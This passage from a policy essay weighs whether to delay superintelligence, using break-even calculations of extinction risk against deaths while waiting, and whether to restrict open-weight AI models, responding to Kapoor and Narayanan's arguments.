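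Bostrom's assumptions also give a break-even point for Amodei's proposal. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of the world's population. If a one-year delay halves the risk, the expected years of life are:

- launching now: (1 − x) × 1,400
- launching in a year: about 1 + 0.9924 × (1 − x/2) × 1,400

The 1 is the year people live through while waiting, and 0.9924 is the share of them who survive it. The two results are equal when x is about 1.4%, so a one-year delay gives people more expected life when x is above that level.

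The second row of the table uses a different death rate. Bostrom simplifies by assuming that everyone faces the same constant chance of dying each year before superintelligence arrives. For people to have 40 years left on average, that chance would have to be 2.5%. This is more than three times the actual death rate, so it overstates how many people would die during a short delay.

| Yearly deaths while waiting | Break-even risk for a one-year delay | Break-even risk for a two-year delay |
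|---|---|---|
| 0.76% of people (actual rate) | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| 2.5% of people (constant rate) | 4.7% | 9.0% |

The 10% risk that Evan Hubinger gave for the next decade is above all four thresholds. The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, which is above the two in the first row only. The superforecasters' 0.38% is below all of them. (The comparison is rough, because the forecasts cover different periods and don't assume that developers launch superintelligence now.)

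These break-even points also depend on how much risk the delay removes and on how much, and how soon, superintelligence could improve medicine. If a one-year delay removed only a tenth of the risk, the break-even point at the actual death rate would rise from 1.4% to 6.4%. If new treatments took decades to develop or added fewer years of life, people would lose less by waiting, and the break-even point would fall.

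Counting future generations would make the case for waiting much stronger. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays could be best on that view if they made extinction less likely. In a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that the paper leaves out other important factors and cannot by itself show which timing is best overall. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. His reading leaves out the cases in which waiting for years is best under Bostrom's model.

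Disasters short of extinction may not justify a general slowdown. Suppose a slowdown cost the world 1% of a year's output, or about $1 trillion. This figure is invented, and the true cost could be far higher or lower. If the slowdown halved the risk of the example's $10 trillion catastrophe, it would be worth the cost only if the risk was above 20% to begin with, higher than any of the advisers estimated. Preventing the damage that Amodei fears from agents taking over the internet, in the hundreds of billions of dollars, would not justify the cost either. The case for slowing therefore depends on the risk of extinction, or of a disaster that kills far more than a million people, unless a slowdown would cost much less than $1 trillion.

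A slowdown could also let a less careful developer take the lead. Suppose, again with invented figures, that slowing cuts a 10% risk of extinction to 5%, but the risk rises to 20% if a rival overtakes. Slowing then lowers the total risk if the chance that it lets a rival overtake is less than one in three. Counting the people who would die during a two-year delay, at the actual death rate, lowers this limit to about one in four.

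The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei wants to reduce that chance by limiting China's access to advanced chips and protecting models from theft. These measures may make the third step of his plan harder. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. The two governments have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

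Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks a year or two would be far too short, because he expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research now to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

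Amodei and Lifland disagree about both how much safety to aim for and how quickly research can provide it. On the assumptions above, cutting a 10% risk to 5% would save far more lives than a one-year delay would lose, even though 5% is far from "very small". Lifland's argument is a good reason not to stop at 5%, but it doesn't show that the first year of delay would be wasted.

A one-year slowdown is therefore worthwhile if the risk of extinction is at least a few percent, the extra research removes about half of that risk, and the leading companies can slow down together without being overtaken. The claim about research has the least evidence. If a year of research removed only a tenth of a 3% risk, the delay would cause more deaths than it prevented among people now alive.

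### Restricting open-weight models

Anyone who has the weights of an AI model, the numbers it learned in training, can run it on their own computers. Developers of closed models can block dangerous requests and cut off users who misuse them. Once they publish the weights, they can do neither, and users can remove the model's safeguards. The case for restricting open release is that doing so would keep the most dangerous abilities away from attackers for longer.

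In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue against such limits. They reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies can release. Thompson does not say exactly which limits he wants, so Kapoor and Narayanan work out what enforcing them would require.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main objection is that governments have no good point at which to control AI. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known. Kapoor and Narayanan say that open models and paid access to closed ones keep the public "at most a few months, not years" behind the frontier. Governments that wanted to keep dangerous abilities from the public would therefore have to restrict paid access too and license each new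 release. A single discovery that made training cheaper could still make these controls ineffective.

Kapoor and Narayanan also fear a permanent increase in state power. They expect the same argument to return with each new technology until officials control much of what people can build, publish and research. The US government once restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption.

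Limits might weaken defence as well. For years, anyone has been able to download software that finds security flaws far faster than people can. Defenders have used it to find and fix flaws in their own systems, which they can access more easily than attackers can. Kapoor and Narayanan would therefore spend more on defence, for example by helping hospitals and power companies test their systems and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures also work against attackers who don't use AI. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had the advantage for a time in the early years of the internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run.

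A short gap between open and closed models is a reason both for and against a restriction. It leaves defenders little time to prepare, which is a reason to want the restriction, but it also suggests that other developers can soon release something equally capable, which is a reason to doubt that the restriction would work. Kapoor and Narayanan do not explain how they arrived at "a few months", and the overall gap might differ from the gap in a dangerous skill such as designing viruses. A legislature needs to know how many months a restriction would add to the gap for that skill, but no published estimate was found.

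The value of those extra months depends on how quickly defenders can use them. Suppose a new closed model reveals weaknesses that attackers could exploit, and an equally capable open model would normally follow 3 months later. A restriction delays the open model by another 6 months. The danger lasts from the open model's release until defenders have fixed the weaknesses. All the figures in the table are invented.

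| Time defenders need | Danger without the restriction | Danger with it | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | None | 100% |
| 12 months | 9 months | 3 months | 67% |
| 60 months | 57 months | 51 months | 11% |

A restriction and better defences can support each other, because faster defence can make a short delay more worthwhile. A six-month delay is very valuable if defenders need a year, but nearly useless if they need five years. Kapoor and Narayanan are right that governments should invest in defence whatever they decide about open models.

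The calculation changes if defenders need the open model too. If losing access to it delayed them from 12 months to 18, the danger would last 9 months with or without the restriction. A restriction helps only if it delays attackers more than defenders. Developers could give hospitals, security researchers and others early access to the closed model. Kapoor and Narayanan call existing industry efforts to help defenders, such as Project Glasswing, important but insufficient.

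In the invented middle model, a group uses AI to kill many people, and the expected loss is $10 billion a year. If all of that danger came from open models, a restriction that shortened the danger by six months would be worth $5 billion. The restriction would be justified only if the users and businesses waiting for the open model lost less than that. If only a fifth of the danger came from open models, the limit would fall to $1 billion. Kapoor and Narayanan do not estimate the losses from waiting.

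The increase in state power has no obvious monetary value, so lawmakers should look at how much authority a rule would give officials. Kapoor and Narayanan fairly ask supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop. A law could, for instance, let a regulator delay the release of a single model for up to six months if the model failed a published test, and let the developer appeal to a court. This would give officials much less power than requiring a licence for every release, though legislators could expand their power later.

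A permanent ban on releasing powerful open models looks like a poor choice on this evidence. It would give officials and a few companies lasting control over the technology, and it would work only if developers elsewhere also withheld such models. The case for a ban would be much stronger if other countries enforced it too, and if it kept a specific dangerous skill from attackers for years without slowing defenders. A six-month delay for a model that fails a test is easier to justify, as long as defenders can use the closed version in the meantime. The delay would achieve nothing if a foreign developer had already released an equally dangerous model.
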